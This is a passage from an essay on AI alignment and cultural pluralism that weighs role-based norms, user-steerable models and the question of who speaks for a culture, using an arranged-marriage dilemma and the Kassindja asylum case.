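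In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that such numbers always exist or that anyone can compare them between people without further moral argument. They also think preferences are the wrong target. People construct their preferences from values and norms, so a preference is only evidence of what matters to them. Raters also usually judge whether a response meets a standard such as helpfulness, rather than whether they would want it themselves. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose training an AI on the norms of its role, which for a chatbot is the role of a good assistant.

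In their account, a good assistant recognizes that some options are incomparable and doesn't pretend to know which is better. It respects the user's values and helps her make an informed choice. It would ask the daughter what she cares about. If she cared most about keeping her family together, it would help her think through the decision on that basis, perhaps by working out how to ask her parents for more time.

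On this view, a rater should consider what a good assistant would say rather than what she would tell her own daughter. Her label then records a judgment about the assistant's role, so it matters who defined that role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people an AI affects to negotiate its norms, and want each norm to be justifiable on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject.

This ideal of an assistant that won't take sides is arguably a cultural preference too. In many families, a good adviser is an aunt who tells you what to do. But an aunt knows the people involved and has to live with the results, while a chatbot has heard only one side of the story and doesn't, so even the aunt might agree that it has reason to hold back.

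Kazeev and Phan raise a different objection, that negotiation may endorse harmful values if the people negotiating the norms hold them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues can reply that a norm requiring daughters to obey their parents unconditionally must be justified to the daughters too, and that they could reasonably reject it. This seems right, but the reply depends heavily on what counts as reasonable, and the parents will think their own objections are reasonable too.

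### Letting the user choose

If users' values differ, perhaps each user should decide which values her chatbot follows. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* that training on average preferences treats real differences between people as noise. They favour letting users customize a model within limits, and they distinguish three ways a model can be pluralistic.

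An Overton-pluralistic model, named after the range of views that the public considers acceptable, presents every reasonable answer. It would give the daughter the case for obeying, the case for refusing and probably some compromises. A steerable model adopts a perspective on request, so she could ask what a devout Hindu or a feminist would advise. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does, which is useful for simulating surveys but very bad for giving advice. If 70% of people favoured obedience, it would tell seven in ten women with her question to obey and the rest to refuse.

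Each version needs a different kind of feedback. The Overton version requires polling people on which answers they consider reasonable, including ones they personally reject. Steering requires raters who hold each perspective, because a secular rater, for example, may not notice that an answer meant to represent a devout perspective is a caricature.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable and which perspectives to allow. They also warn that presenting every view can create a false balance and that broad categories can stereotype people. A model could say how much support each answer has, although they note that models struggled with this in 2024. Letting the daughter describe her values in her own words would reduce the stereotyping. A harder problem is that she may choose a traditional adviser because she has never felt free to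 choose another, or because her father set up the phone. A company could let her change the setting privately and include the information about her right to refuse in every version. It would then rely on a minimum set of rights as well as on her choice.

### Who may speak for a culture

Fauziya Kassindja grew up in Togo, where her father opposed the local custom of excision, or female genital cutting. He was rich enough to defy it, and her four older sisters married without being cut. He died when she was 16. An aunt then took charge of her, arranged a marriage and prepared to have her cut, but other relatives helped her escape. According to Rachels and Rachels, the United States imprisoned her for nearly 18 months before granting her asylum.

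Fauziya, her father, her aunt and her other relatives all came from the same Togolese family. A company that recruited either her father or her aunt as a rater would have learned something true about Togo. Graeber thought cultural relativists always had to decide who speaks for a culture, and in this case that decision would have determined what the model told a frightened girl.

Some methods contain an implicit decision about whose values should count. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) uses cultural consensus theory to compare language models with people in 10 countries. This anthropological method estimates a group's shared answers and scores each member's cultural competence by how well their answers fit that consensus. This makes sense for finding out which foods people serve at a wedding. On a contested custom, however, it could rate a girl who rejects the custom as knowing less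 about her culture than an aunt who accepts it.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving priority to the raters whom a harm would affect most directly, partly because they tend to know more about it. This can reverse the result. Suppose a survey covers 1,000 adults, including 200 young unmarried women. If 75% of the other 800 favour obedience and 40% of the young women do, 680 people (600 + 80), or 68%, are in favour, although 60% of the young women, whose marriages are at stake, disagree. A sampling formula cannot determine which figure should count. Parents have a stake too, particularly where they depend on their children in old age, but they would not have to live with the husband. *Justice After Identity* (2026) notes that majority values can impose serious burdens on minorities, and treats preferences as evidence about alignment rather than as its final standard.

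Schmer-Galunder (2026), in *Culture in the Code*, wants to return "interpretive sovereignty" to the communities that AI affects. Her example is the Balinese cockfight, which the anthropologist Clifford Geertz studied. A man who bets much of his yearly income on a bird that will probably lose looks irrational until you learn that the bet concerns loyalty and saving face. The daughter's obedience could likewise express fear, affection or a bargain with her parents, and a preference label would not show which. People from her community are much better placed to tell than engineers abroad.

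But understanding a custom doesn't give someone authority over the people who live under it. A grandmother in Jaipur may know exactly how refusing a marriage would affect the family's standing and a younger sister's prospects. A model that advises the daughter should learn this from people like the grandmother, but it doesn't have to accept her judgment about whom the daughter should marry. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that shared principles are legitimate only if people first have a recognized right to speak about them and influence them. For rules about marriage, that right would have to extend to daughters who disagree with their parents, and a company that recruited only community leaders would probably never hear from those daughters.
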